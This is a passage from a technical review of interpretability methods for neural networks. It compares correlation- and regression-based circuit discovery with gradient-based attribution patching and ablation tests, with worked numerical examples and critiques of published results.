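CorrSteer also provides little evidence about circuits, because it correlates features with success at a task and never with one another. Its results concern which features are useful for steering and contain no evidence about edges. The pruning step gives some idea of how often a correlation with success holds up under intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B, 24 of 31 selected features passed this step for MMLU, but only 5 of 31 did for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam.

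The control experiments are weak evidence that correlation finds the features behind correct answers. Accuracy on MMLU fell to 6.29% with randomly chosen features and to 6.24% with shuffled right-or-wrong labels. Cho and colleagues describe these results as close to chance, but guessing among four options would give 25%, so the steered model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The controls therefore mainly show that careless steering can break a model.

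When Cho and colleagues applied features selected on one benchmark to another, they did worse than features selected on the target benchmark in 10 of 12 cases. The two exceptions both involved features from MMLU, which reached 64.01% on ambiguous BBQ questions, against 62.08% for BBQ's own features, and 19.67% on MMLU-Pro, against 17.56%. But the MMLU features lowered accuracy on disambiguated BBQ questions from 75.42% to 74.62%. Some of what the correlations detect therefore seems to be common to answering multiple-choice questions. Formatting explains only a little of it, since steering without the features for punctuation, code and the like kept 89% of the gain on MMLU.

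In a less favourable outside test, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, applied CorrSteer to DeepSeek-7B and found no significant improvement on MMLU. They also ablated 300 SAE features one at a time, chosen partly for their correlation with correctness, and the typical effect was negligible. The different model and autoencoders may explain some of the contrast with Cho's results, and Miao and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Their method trains a small network, called a probe, to predict from a whole layer's activity how far the model's confidence in each answer is off, and then corrects the answer probabilities directly. It raised accuracy on the same questions from 50.84% to 53.97%. Because the method adjusts only the output and not the layer's activity, this gain shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the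 model uses it.

Their probes also help to roughly separate the two limits. Deep probes, which can represent curves and joint effects, did not meaningfully outperform linear ones. But linear probes could combine weak signals from thousands of dimensions, which one-at-a-time selection could not do. For predicting correct answers in these models, a linear function was good enough, provided that it used the whole layer rather than a single feature.

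## Linear approximations of a nonlinear network: regression and gradients

Researchers approximate a network with straight lines in two ways. Correlation and regression fit a line to recordings from many inputs, while gradient-based methods compute how steeply the output changes at one input. The fitted line has the smallest average error over its dataset, but it may be wrong on every input. The gradient gives a tangent, which is exact at one point but can be badly wrong further away.

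### A regression for every component

A regression can use all the earlier components at once, which a pairwise correlation can't. CircuitLasso, the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, models each component j as

xⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ + εⱼ

where the sum runs over the earlier components, Aᵢⱼ is the weight of component i, and the residual εⱼ is whatever the sum fails to predict. A nonzero weight counts as an edge from i to j.

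Fitting the weights together removes some links that a correlation graph would keep. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and a later component C copies A. B then also has a correlation of 0.8 with C, but a regression of C on both A and B gives B a weight of zero.

An ordinary regression gives nearly every predictor some weight, so the graph would be almost complete. CircuitLasso therefore minimises

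squared prediction error + λ Σ |Aᵢⱼ|

The second term is the L1 penalty, or lasso, and λ sets its strength. If the predictors are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the penalty moves every weight toward zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.2, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.6 and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.

The regression as described so far would allow a later component to predict an earlier one. CircuitLasso therefore sorts the components in the order the network computes them, with attention before the MLP in each layer, and fixes every weight at zero unless the predictor comes from an earlier location. Only the blocks above the diagonal of the full weight table can then be nonzero, so the paper calls the constraint block upper triangular. This constraint rules out loops and splits the problem into a separate regression for each location.

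A network produces the same activity every time it runs on the same prompt, so the residual can't be the random noise that textbook regressions usually assume. The paper calls it linearization error, and it contains curvature, products of inputs and the influence of components missing from the model. If the true relationship were a straight line plus noise, more recordings would bring the weights closer to values that hold everywhere. Because the relationship is curved, no such values exist. More recordings only identify the line that best fits that dataset, and a dataset that covers another part of the curve will have a different best line.

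The paper argues that a linear model is still good enough to show which edges exist, since a real dependency almost always produces a nonzero weight. This is reasonable, because exact cancellation, as in XOR, is rare. But the L1 penalty also removes small weights. For example, if two independent features are each on for 1% of tokens, their AND has a weight of only 0.01 on each.

### The hunger feature and the "-self" feature

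To see such a circuit in a language model, the researchers ran GPT-2 small on 8,551 short sentences from linguistics publications and fitted the regression to its SAE features, 32,768 per layer. Parts of the resulting graph look sensible. For example, a layer 12 feature for words ending in "-self" traces back through similar features in layers 11, 10, 9 and 8. But a layer 11 feature for hunger and thirst also has an edge to the "-self" feature. The researchers call this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentence.

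The data preparation probably contributed. The researchers averaged each feature over all the tokens of a sentence before fitting anything, so two features can seem to be active together when they respond to different words. In one of the sentences, "He said that himself was hungry," the "-self" feature is active only on "himself". Information in GPT-2 travels only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing the network computes at "hungry" can have affected that feature. The regression can't correct for this because its predictors don't include the shared cause, which is the choice of words in the sentence.

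The paper warns that the weights should be used only to rank dependencies, not read as exact causal effects. That warning is too weak for this example, because the edge itself is wrong, not just its weight.

The researchers also checked the circuits by ablation. Ablating features inside GPT-2 gave results comparable to those of a gradient-based method, which is reasonable evidence that the chosen features matter. However, they tested the edges by setting weights to zero in the regression model and measuring how that model's predictions changed. This identifies the edges that matter to the regression model, but GPT-2 might not use those edges.

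### Gradients and attribution patching

Let a be a component's activity on the original prompt, a′ its activity on an altered prompt, and m the score of interest, such as the logit difference. Activation patching measures the true effect, m(a′) − m(a). Attribution patching, a gradient-based method that Neel Nanda proposed, estimates it as

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × dm/da

with the slope dm/da taken at a. If the activity is a vector, the product becomes a sum over its entries.

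One backward pass, the calculation also used to train networks, gives the slope for every component. Attribution patching therefore needs two ordinary passes and one backward pass, while activation patching needs a new pass for every component. This saves a lot of computation in large models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token.

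*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended the idea to edges with edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from u to v, EAP multiplies the change in u's output by the slope of the score with respect to v's input. EAP matched published circuits better than ACDC, which intervenes on the edges, in two of three tasks. Yet it estimated the true effects poorly. In the docstring task, its estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the patching results and were typically about twice too large. EAP can still find a circuit because it only has to rank the important edges near the top, which it can do with quite inaccurate estimates.

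In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied attribution patching to SAE features. Using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they estimated each feature's effect on the model's preference between "is" and "are", and kept the features whose effect was above a threshold. They scored the edges in a similar way. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

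That comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are. The circuits also contain error terms, which hold all the activity that an autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and performance collapsed when Marks and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream. They also excluded the first third of each circuit from the test, because early components tend to respond to specific words that the test sentences didn't share.

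### When the slope is flat

The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. At x = 6, its output is 0.9975 and its slope, σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)), is 0.0025. If a researcher removes the input by setting it to 0, the output falls to 0.5, a drop of about 0.50. The tangent at x = 6 predicts a drop of 6 × 0.0025, or about 0.015, which underestimates the effect by a factor of more than 30.

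Fitting a line to data doesn't help if the data come from the same flat region. For inputs spread evenly between 5 and 7, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.0027 and predicts that removing the input would lower the output by 0.016. The correlation over that range is still 0.97, because the curve is almost straight there and correlation doesn't measure how much the output changes. A correlation graph with a threshold of 0.9 would keep the link but wouldn't show that removing the input would halve the output. CircuitLasso could easily drop the link, since there is hardly any variation in the output to predict.

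Adding prompts on which the input is low or absent improves the fitted line, which predicts a fall of 0.42 when inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 6. The extra prompts don't change the tangent at 6, so its failure needs a different remedy.

This problem is common in attention heads. Kramár and colleagues note that when only one key changes, a head's attention to that token is a sigmoid of its query-key score, so a head that already gives the token nearly all of its attention is on the flat part of the curve. In Pythia-12B, many of the important components that attribution patching ranked too low were queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed the attention weights. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes those attention weights exactly and uses the tangent only for the rest of the network.

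Even a fairly accurate tangent can fail when two effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the score by 1.00 along one route and lowers it by 0.90 along another, its true total effect is 0.10. Overestimating the negative effect by 11% brings the estimated total almost to zero, and the component drops out of the ranking.

The tangent is useless for some scores. Researchers often measure the effect of a patch by the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched network's predictions are from its normal ones. Without a patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its slope there is zero for every component. Syed and colleagues used other scores for this reason.

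### Repairs to the tangent

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope at several points between the two activities. For a single component, the result approaches the true effect as the number of points grows. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combines integrated gradients with EAP to make EAP-ig. To save time, EAP-ig blends the token vectors of the two prompts and measures the slopes on five blends. Because of this shortcut, it isn't guaranteed to become exact, however many blends it uses.

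Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. In a task on matching verbs to subjects, plain EAP's circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges were completely unfaithful, partly because plain EAP underestimated the importance of the connection between the token vectors and the first MLP. EAP-ig did not have this problem. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

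Marks and colleagues instead interpolate each component's own activation in ten steps, which takes longer in deep networks. They found that a single gradient estimated the effects of most SAE features accurately but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where averaging gradients over the steps clearly improved the estimates. *EAP-GP* (2025) argues that much of a straight path can still lie in regions where the gradient is small, and follows the steepest gradient instead.

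Another option is to measure how the slope changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a correction for curvature, either once or at several steps along the way. Applied to the sigmoid, the methods give these results:

| Approximation | Predicted fall in output |
|---|---|
| Tangent at 6 | 0.015 |
| Line fitted to inputs from 5 to 7 | 0.016 |
| Tangent at 6 with curvature correction | 0.059 |
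| Slope averaged over five points | 0.35 |
| Slope averaged over ten points | 0.42 |
| Line fitted to inputs from 0 to 6 | 0.42 |
| Five steps with curvature correction | 0.49 |
| True change | 0.50 |

A single correction barely helps here because the curvature at 6 is also close to zero, but it can still serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the tangent's estimate, and treat the estimate as unreliable when this ratio is around 1 or higher. For the sigmoid, the ratio is about 3.

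In Llama-3.1-8B, correcting in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from nonlinear steps later in the network and very little from the component being patched. Correcting only for a neuron's own curvature raised the error to more than 750%. Computing one nonlinear step exactly, as AtP* does with the softmax, can therefore fix only part of the problem.

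Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backward through the network. For example, the activation function SiLU multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, and the relevance rule treats the sigmoid factor as a constant. At x = −1.28, SiLU is at its minimum and its slope is zero, so the tangent predicts that setting the input to zero will have no effect. The sigmoid factor there is 0.22, so the rule predicts a change of 1.28 × 0.22 = 0.28. This is exact because the rule replaces the tangent with a line through the origin and the current point. If the input changed to a value other than zero, the prediction would again be only an approximation.

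On IOI, the correlation with true patching effects for MLP outputs rose from 0.20 with the gradient to 0.99 with relevance patching in GPT-2 small, and from 0.01 to 0.96 in GPT-2 large. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, it fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.96. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, relevance patching reached only 0.62 for MLP outputs, compared with 0.47 for the gradient. These are Pearson correlations, so even a value near 1 doesn't show that the estimates are the right size.

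Researchers can also use a few real interventions to correct the linear estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched 256 neurons per layer on each prompt in Gemma-2-9B. Some were a representative sample, and the rest had the largest estimated effects. The linear approximation's errors on a given prompt tended to have the same sign, so the researchers shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. The average error was 17 to 26% lower than when they spent the same time measuring only the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

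### What the benchmark comparison shows

Published circuits are an uncertain standard for comparing these methods, because people found them by hand and may have missed parts. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small transformers whose circuits they knew in advance. They trained 85 of them to match short programs, so that swapping activity in a chosen component had the same effect as swapping the matching step of the program. The training also penalised the transformer if a swap anywhere else changed its answer.

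*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* tested CircuitLasso on 16 of these networks and on an IOI network from the same collection. It measured errors by structural Hamming distance, which here is the number of missing and spurious edges combined. The averages below are for the 16 synthetic networks and come from the paper's case-by-case results. The bottom row is for a graph with no edges.

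| Method | Errors, all 17 networks | Errors, 16 synthetic | Runtime per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 2.19 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 2.35 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | 2.06 | about 60 s |
| Empty graph | – | 3.31 | – |

The linear version had the same average error as EAP-ig in 12 of the 16 synthetic cases and a slightly higher one in the other four, which the paper describes as parity at a third of the runtime. The nonlinear version made the fewest errors but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. Curvature therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in these networks.

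But none of the methods recovered the circuits well. Nine of the 16 synthetic circuits have only two edges, so a method can score well by finding almost nothing. The linear version made about one fewer error per network than the empty graph. Missed edges made up 81% of its errors. On average, it found 40% of a circuit's edges, compared with 49% for EAP-ig. In two of the larger cases, both methods did worse than the empty graph.

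The IOI result is less favourable to CircuitLasso than the average suggests. If all 17 networks count equally, the figures imply about 16 errors on IOI for both linear CircuitLasso and EAP-ig, but only 12 for plain EAP. The paper calls this the "real" IOI case, but it uses a network with six layers and vectors of 64 numbers, not GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues trained this network to carry out a simplified version of the circuit that Wang's team found.

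The paper also describes EAP and EAP-ig as intervention-based, although both use gradients to estimate what interventions would do. Its test therefore compares one linear approximation with another. The closest link to real interventions comes from Gupta and colleagues, who found no statistically significant difference on the 16 networks between EAP-ig and ACDC, which does intervene. Plain EAP did clearly worse. The team noticed that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect accuracy. If so, the benchmark puts plain gradients at a disadvantage they might not have in an ordinary model. CircuitLasso had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the original and altered prompts together, like fitting the sigmoid on inputs from 0 to 6 rather than from 5 to 7.

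The parity result is good evidence that recorded activity can reveal about as much as gradients do in a small network that performs one task, but it is weak evidence about language models. Gupta and colleagues treat the benchmark as a minimum standard: a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on larger models, but one that passes may still fail there. Relevance patching's weaker results in Qwen2-7B show that accuracy in small models doesn't always carry over to larger ones.

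The inputs may be the most important difference for a correlation-based method. Gupta and colleagues sampled inputs at random for the synthetic networks, whereas related words and topics constantly occur together in ordinary text. The benchmark therefore leaves out most of what produced the false edge between hunger and "-self".

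## When correlated components are not causally connected

Two components can be active together because they share an upstream cause, called a common driver, even though neither affects the other. CircuitLasso's false edge between the hunger feature and the "-self" feature arose this way, because the wording of the sentences drove both. A correlation graph may also show a direct edge that the network doesn't have when one component affects another only through a third. If A drives B and B drives C, then A and C rise and fall together, and the graph may connect A directly to C.

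### How strong a false link can be

Suppose a driver D feeds two components, A and B, and all three have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

A = 0.9 D + noise

B = 0.9 D + separate noise

A and B share nothing except D, so their correlation is the product of their correlations with D, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A graph with a threshold of 0.8 would include this false edge and leave out a real edge with a correlation of 0.5. For the correlation between A and B to exceed the threshold of 0.9 that Deng and colleagues used, D would need a correlation of about 0.95 with each component.

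Correlations also multiply along a chain. If A is linked to C only through B, and each link has a correlation of 0.8, then A and C have a correlation of 0.64. When the links are strong, many pairs that are not neighbours are also strongly correlated. Suppose a network carries a feature through 12 layers, and each copy has a correlation of 0.99 with the next. The first and last copies still have a correlation of 0.90, so a threshold of 0.85 would link all 66 pairs of copies, although only 11 of the pairs are neighbours.

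If a common driver B feeds A and C with links of 0.8, the three correlations are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64, the same as in the chain. No calculation on the correlations alone can therefore distinguish the two structures. An intervention would distinguish them, because ablating A changes C in the chain but not when B drives both. The order of the layers can also distinguish them, but only if the researcher has recorded B, since a driver has to come before both of the components it feeds.

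### Partial correlation and network deconvolution

Partial correlation measures what is left of a link after adjusting for a third component. The researcher predicts A from B with the best straight line, predicts C from B in the same way, and correlates the two sets of errors. The result is

r(A, C given B) = [r(A,C) − r(A,B) × r(B,C)] / √[(1 − r(A,B)²) × (1 − r(B,C)²)]

In the chain, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the shortcut disappears. Adjusting for D also removes the false link of 0.81. To adjust for all the other components at once, researchers invert the correlation matrix. If P is the inverse, the partial correlation of components i and j is −Pᵢⱼ / √(Pᵢᵢ × Pⱼⱼ). For the chain, this gives 0.62 for each real link and 0 for the shortcut.

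Adjusting for the wrong component can create a correlation between two independent components. If A and B are independent and each has a correlation of 0.6 with a later component C, their partial correlation given C is −0.56. For a given value of C, a high A tends to occur with a low B. Researchers can avoid this in a transformer by adjusting only for components that the network computes before the later member of the pair.

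Biologists have a similar problem when they work out which genes regulate which. They can build a graph by comparing the genes' measured activity with a score such as correlation or mutual information, as Wang, Lai and Grebogi (2017) describe in *Data Based Identification and Prediction of Nonlinear and Complex Dynamical Systems*. Network deconvolution, which Soheil Feizi and colleagues proposed in 2013, treats the observed scores as the sum of direct links and paths of every length:

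G(observed) = G(direct) + G(direct)² + G(direct)³ + …

The squared matrix contains the two-step paths, the cubed matrix the three-step paths, and so on. If the series converges, it has a simple solution:

G(direct) = G(observed) × [I + G(observed)]⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. For a correlation matrix C with its diagonal set to zero, this works out as I − C⁻¹. The formula therefore removes the same links as partial correlation and only rescales the others. In practice, users often have to shrink the scores first to make the series converge, and then the two methods no longer agree exactly.

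Keeping only the links from earlier components to later ones builds the layer order into the formula. This still removes the shortcut in the chain, but it makes the result worse in the common-driver case. If the network computes A before B, the false link between them stays at 0.81. The real link from D to B falls from 0.90 to 0.17 because the formula treats D → A → B as a real path and attributes most of D's effect on B to it.

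Lin, Das and colleagues (2017) tested such corrections in *Differential Covariance*, using simulated neurons with known wiring. Each of 50 recorded neurons sent signals to the neurons three and four places further along, and ten unrecorded neurons sent signals to many of the recorded ones. The scores below, from one of their settings, are roughly the chance that a real connection ranks above a false one.

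| Source of the false link | Covariance | Partial covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Unrecorded driver | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Recorded driver | 0 | 0 |

Partial covariance nearly solved the problem of chains but failed completely on recorded drivers, which should have been the easy case. One likely reason is that a neuron's voltage builds up over time, so the driver's present value doesn't fully account for what it sent earlier. Neighbouring neurons in this wiring also send signals to a common target, and adjusting for that target can make them appear linked. This failure may not carry over to transformers, which have no such time lag and whose layer order shows which components to leave out of the adjustment. The result for unrecorded drivers was fragile. With a different wiring pattern, the score was 0.61 in one setting and 0.49 in another, which is no better than guessing.

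### Why adjustment is difficult in a transformer

Every component in a transformer depends on the prompt, so common drivers are everywhere, and researchers record only some of them. O'Neill and Bui recorded attention heads but no MLPs. SAE features leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Adjusting for an imperfect record of a driver can leave much of the false correlation in place. If the recorded feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the real driver D in the example above, its correlation with A and with B is 0.81. Adjusting for that feature reduces the false correlation between A and B only from 0.81 to 0.45.

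Recording every component creates a different problem, because a network is deterministic. To test whether A affects C directly, a researcher would want to hold every other influence on C fixed while A varies. But the network computes A from earlier components, so A can't vary once those are fixed. Fixing the whole previous layer, including A, also fixes C. The partial correlation is then undefined, because its numerator and denominator are both zero.

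The calculation becomes unstable well before that point. In a chain with two links of 0.99, the correlation between A and C should be 0.9801. If the researcher measures 0.985 instead, this error of about 0.005 raises the partial correlation from 0 to about 0.25 and produces a false edge.

In practice, some variation is usually left over, but much of it may be curvature, because partial correlation only subtracts a linear fit on B and doesn't hold B fixed. Suppose that A is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, that B = ReLU(A), and that C = ReLU(B − 0.5). C depends only on B, and there is no noise. The partial correlation of A and C given B is still −0.375, which a researcher could easily mistake for a direct inhibitory edge.

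Interventions supply the missing variation because a researcher can set A to a value its inputs would never have produced while leaving the rest of its layer unchanged. Several studies have used interventions to check graphs built from correlations.

### Testing a graph of SAE features

Balcells and colleagues built a graph of about 300,000 SAE features in GPT-2 small and scored its six billion feature pairs by Pearson correlation, Jaccard similarity and two one-way measures, necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the later feature's active tokens on which the earlier feature is also active. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's active tokens on which the later feature is also active.

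They used the one-way scores to look for logic gates. A later feature resembles an AND gate if it has two earlier partners, each with a necessity of at least 0.999. For example, a feature for mentions of Estonia has one partner for places in the Baltic region and another for place names, especially Estonian ones. The later feature resembles an OR gate if the sufficiency scores are that high instead. One such feature, for the word "Life", has one partner for organisations with "Life" in their names and another for terms like "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

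The AND-like examples are weaker evidence than they look. High necessity means that the later feature is rarely active unless both partners are, but an AND gate must also be active whenever both partners are. For example, if two earlier features are active together on 500 tokens, and the later feature is active on 100 of those tokens and nowhere else, both necessity scores are 1. Yet the later feature is active on only 20% of the tokens where both partners are. The word "Estonia" is also an obvious common cause of all three features' activity in the example.

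To test for causation, Balcells and colleagues sorted feature pairs into ten bands by score. For each pair of adjacent layers, they sampled ten feature pairs from every band, set the earlier feature to zero and measured the average change in the later one. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in so that it couldn't distort the result. For all four scores, the average effect was larger in the higher bands, though the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity. They describe the scores as at least weak indicators of causal effect and advise readers to treat the graph as primarily correlational.

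Even this modest result is probably due in large part to features that the residual stream simply carries forward. For example, a feature for the word "panic" has a close match in each of the first several layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers. Ablating one of these features removes its direction from the residual stream, so its match in the next layer loses its input. This effect is causal even though the network computes nothing new between the two features.

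The sampling also limits the conclusion. Most of the six billion scores are close to zero, but the test drew the same number of pairs from every score band. It shows that effects tend to grow with the score, but not what share of the links above a given threshold are causal. Anyone who reads the graph as a circuit needs to know that share.

The graph can help find inaccurate feature descriptions even when correlated features aren't causally connected, because two features that are nearly always active together probably respond to the same thing. Balcells and colleagues looked for strongly correlated features whose descriptions, written by GPT-3.5, disagreed. In one pair with a correlation of 0.99, one description mentioned padding or cushioning and the other mentioned objects with flat surfaces. The first feature actually responded to the words "pad" and "pads".

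### Testing clusters of attention heads

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) asked whether attention heads that are active together also function together. For each of 2,000 examples, Xu recorded the largest attention weight each head gave to any token and marked the head as "on" if that weight was above the head's own median. Xu then predicted each head's state from the states of all the others, which is the on/off counterpart of partial correlation, and grouped the heads by the strength of these links. In each test, Xu set the outputs of the heads in one cluster to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size.

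Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary, or "dense", language models. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 alternative MLPs and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so ablating a useful circuit should increase the loss.

| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss, cluster | Change in loss, random heads | Change in accuracy, cluster (points) |
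|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | −0.75 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | – |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | −17.4 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | −6.8 |
| OLMoE, natural, discovery group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −1.7 |
| OLMoE, natural, other inputs | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 | +1.2 |

Xu counts all four dense tests as passes, one of them weak. The natural-text result for OLMo 1B is the most convincing, since accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. But the cluster lies entirely in the first two layers, whereas Xu's standard procedure draws the random heads from anywhere outside the cluster. If early heads matter more in general, some of the gap is unrelated to co-activation. The synthetic tests provide weaker evidence. OLMo 1B got only 1% of the synthetic examples right before any ablation,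 so its accuracy could hardly fall further.

Xu also relied on labels from earlier work that sorted heads by what they attend to, using them to choose the number of clusters and, in part, the cluster to test. The results therefore don't show that co-activation alone could have identified the right heads. Adjusting for the other heads doesn't seem to have helped, since plain mutual information matched the labels about twice as well as the adjusted measure in the two dense models.

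When Xu clustered all the natural-text examples from OLMoE together, almost nothing matched the labels. Xu suspected that routing changed which heads were active together, sorted the examples into four groups by their routing, and found a clear pattern in one group. This pattern matched the labels better than any found in ten random divisions of the same data. But ablating the 22 heads in this pattern lowered the loss, and did so more on inputs outside the group than inside it. The heads were active together, but there is no sign that they formed a circuit for the inputs on which Xu found them.

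That failure appeared in one mixture-of-experts model under one crude kind of ablation. Removing random heads also improved the loss on natural text in all three models, so the chosen positions may be unusual. Xu suggests that many of OLMoE's heads make its predictions slightly worse at those positions.

Xu's preferred measure, the raw score or logit of the correct token, makes the results harder to interpret because only differences between logits affect a prediction. In Pythia's natural-text test, this logit fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05, and Xu concludes that later layers had partly made up for the missing heads. But the loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the correct token's logit. The first term must therefore have fallen by 2.95, so most of the drop affected competing tokens as well. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better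 evidence that the cluster matters.

Xu also followed heads through training and found that what a head attends to is a poor guide to whether the model depends on it. Early in Pythia's training, the heads that would become previous-token heads already attended strongly to the previous token, but ablating them did no harm. In OLMo, ablating the heads that would later attend to the start of the text reduced accuracy before they began attending to it.

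### Shared inputs and shared effects

Kendiukhov's co-activation graph for Geneformer, a model of gene activity, included 91 to 95% of the later features that ablation affected. This overlap was barely above chance between layers 0 and 5, and no better between the other two pairs of layers. Between layers 5 and 11, the graph had links to 94.8% of all later features and to the same share of those affected by ablation. Between layers 11 and 17, it had links to 91.3% of all later features and 91.7% of the affected ones.

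A fair test would start from the same source features in both graphs and compare individual links. This is computationally feasible, at least for one layer of a model this size. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, took 17.7 hours to ablate all 4,065 regularly active features of layer 5 on 20 cells each and measure the effects in three later layers.

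An edge that passes such a test is causal within the network but may reflect only a correlation in the biological data. Kendiukhov compared circuits from Geneformer and scGPT with laboratory experiments that had turned down individual genes in living cells. The circuits predicted the direction of the change correctly in 56.4% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and the predicted sizes had almost no relation to the real ones. The models had apparently learned which genes are active together.

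Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared what drives a network's units with what the units do. They trained 249 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and grouped the units within each layer in eight ways. Four of the measures look upstream. They treat two units as similar if their activity varies together across images, or if the same changes to the pixels affect both. The other four look downstream, at how the units affect the output or the training loss. One of these is the average of

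∂²L / ∂hᵢ∂hⱼ

which measures how much the effect of unit i on the loss L depends on the activity of unit j.

The upstream measures generally agreed with one another about which units belong together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Units in the same layer of such a network can't affect one another, so any correlation between them must come from shared inputs. Two units might both respond to a loop at the top of a digit, while one makes the answer "8" more likely and the other makes "6" less likely. An upstream measure would group them together even though they affect the output differently.

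Lange and colleagues found the same mismatch in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. Digit recognition may not need separate modules, so a network trained on a more structured task might show better agreement. Still, the study gives no reason to expect that grouping components by correlation will also group them by function.

### Causes that ablation misses

Ablation can also miss causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, accepts that interventions give more faithful evidence than correlations, but argues that they work poorly when an effect has several causes, each sufficient alone. If either A or B can switch on C, and both are active, removing A changes nothing. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own test, because they ablated one feature at a time. It would occur in their OR-like pairs, where a high correlation could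 correctly indicate a cause that ablation misses.

Lange and colleagues found that dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, can produce backup units. It made groups of units behave almost like copies of one another. Such units correlate strongly without any causal link between them, and when a researcher ablates one, the others can compensate.

Ablating several components together can reveal hidden backup components. In the exhaustive study, Kendiukhov removed features from layer 5 of Geneformer one, two and three at a time, using eight groups of three. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of the 5,000 cases with a measurable effect, and larger in 0.14%.

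Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy and concludes that the model has no logic gates that need several features at once, but the numbers don't support either conclusion very well. If A and B are backups for each other, removing either one does nothing and removing both does a lot, so the combined effect is larger than the sum of the individual effects. If C needs both A and B, removing either one switches C off and removing the other has no further effect, so the combined effect is half the sum. Kendiukhov's results therefore look more like AND gates, or overlapping effects, than like backups. For these eight groups, at least, ablating one feature at a time would have missed very little.

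### Patterns that predict without causing

Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) defend correlations for a different purpose. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, they found that attention patterns in small transformers could predict how the models would behave on unfamiliar inputs. They argue that intervention is therefore not the only basis for explaining a model's behaviour.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) extended earlier work by training 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were valid. A model could get every training example right by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal or that the parentheses were properly nested. The test strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers but were not properly nested, so a model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

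On ordinary strings, some attention heads reliably distinguished positions where closing parentheses had so far outnumbered opening ones. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings. This was true among both two-layer and three-layer models, so the relationship wasn't just due to the number of layers.

The researchers then forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all the earlier tokens. Some models had heads that consistently attended to the violations in the test strings, and these models became worse at applying the nesting rule. More commonly, heads switched between attending to violations and avoiding them, depending on how the string ended, and models with these heads became better at applying the rule. Both attention patterns predicted the rule about equally well, although the second had made models worse at applying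 it. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned English statements into questions, a similar attention pattern again predicted the rule, but ablating it made essentially no difference.

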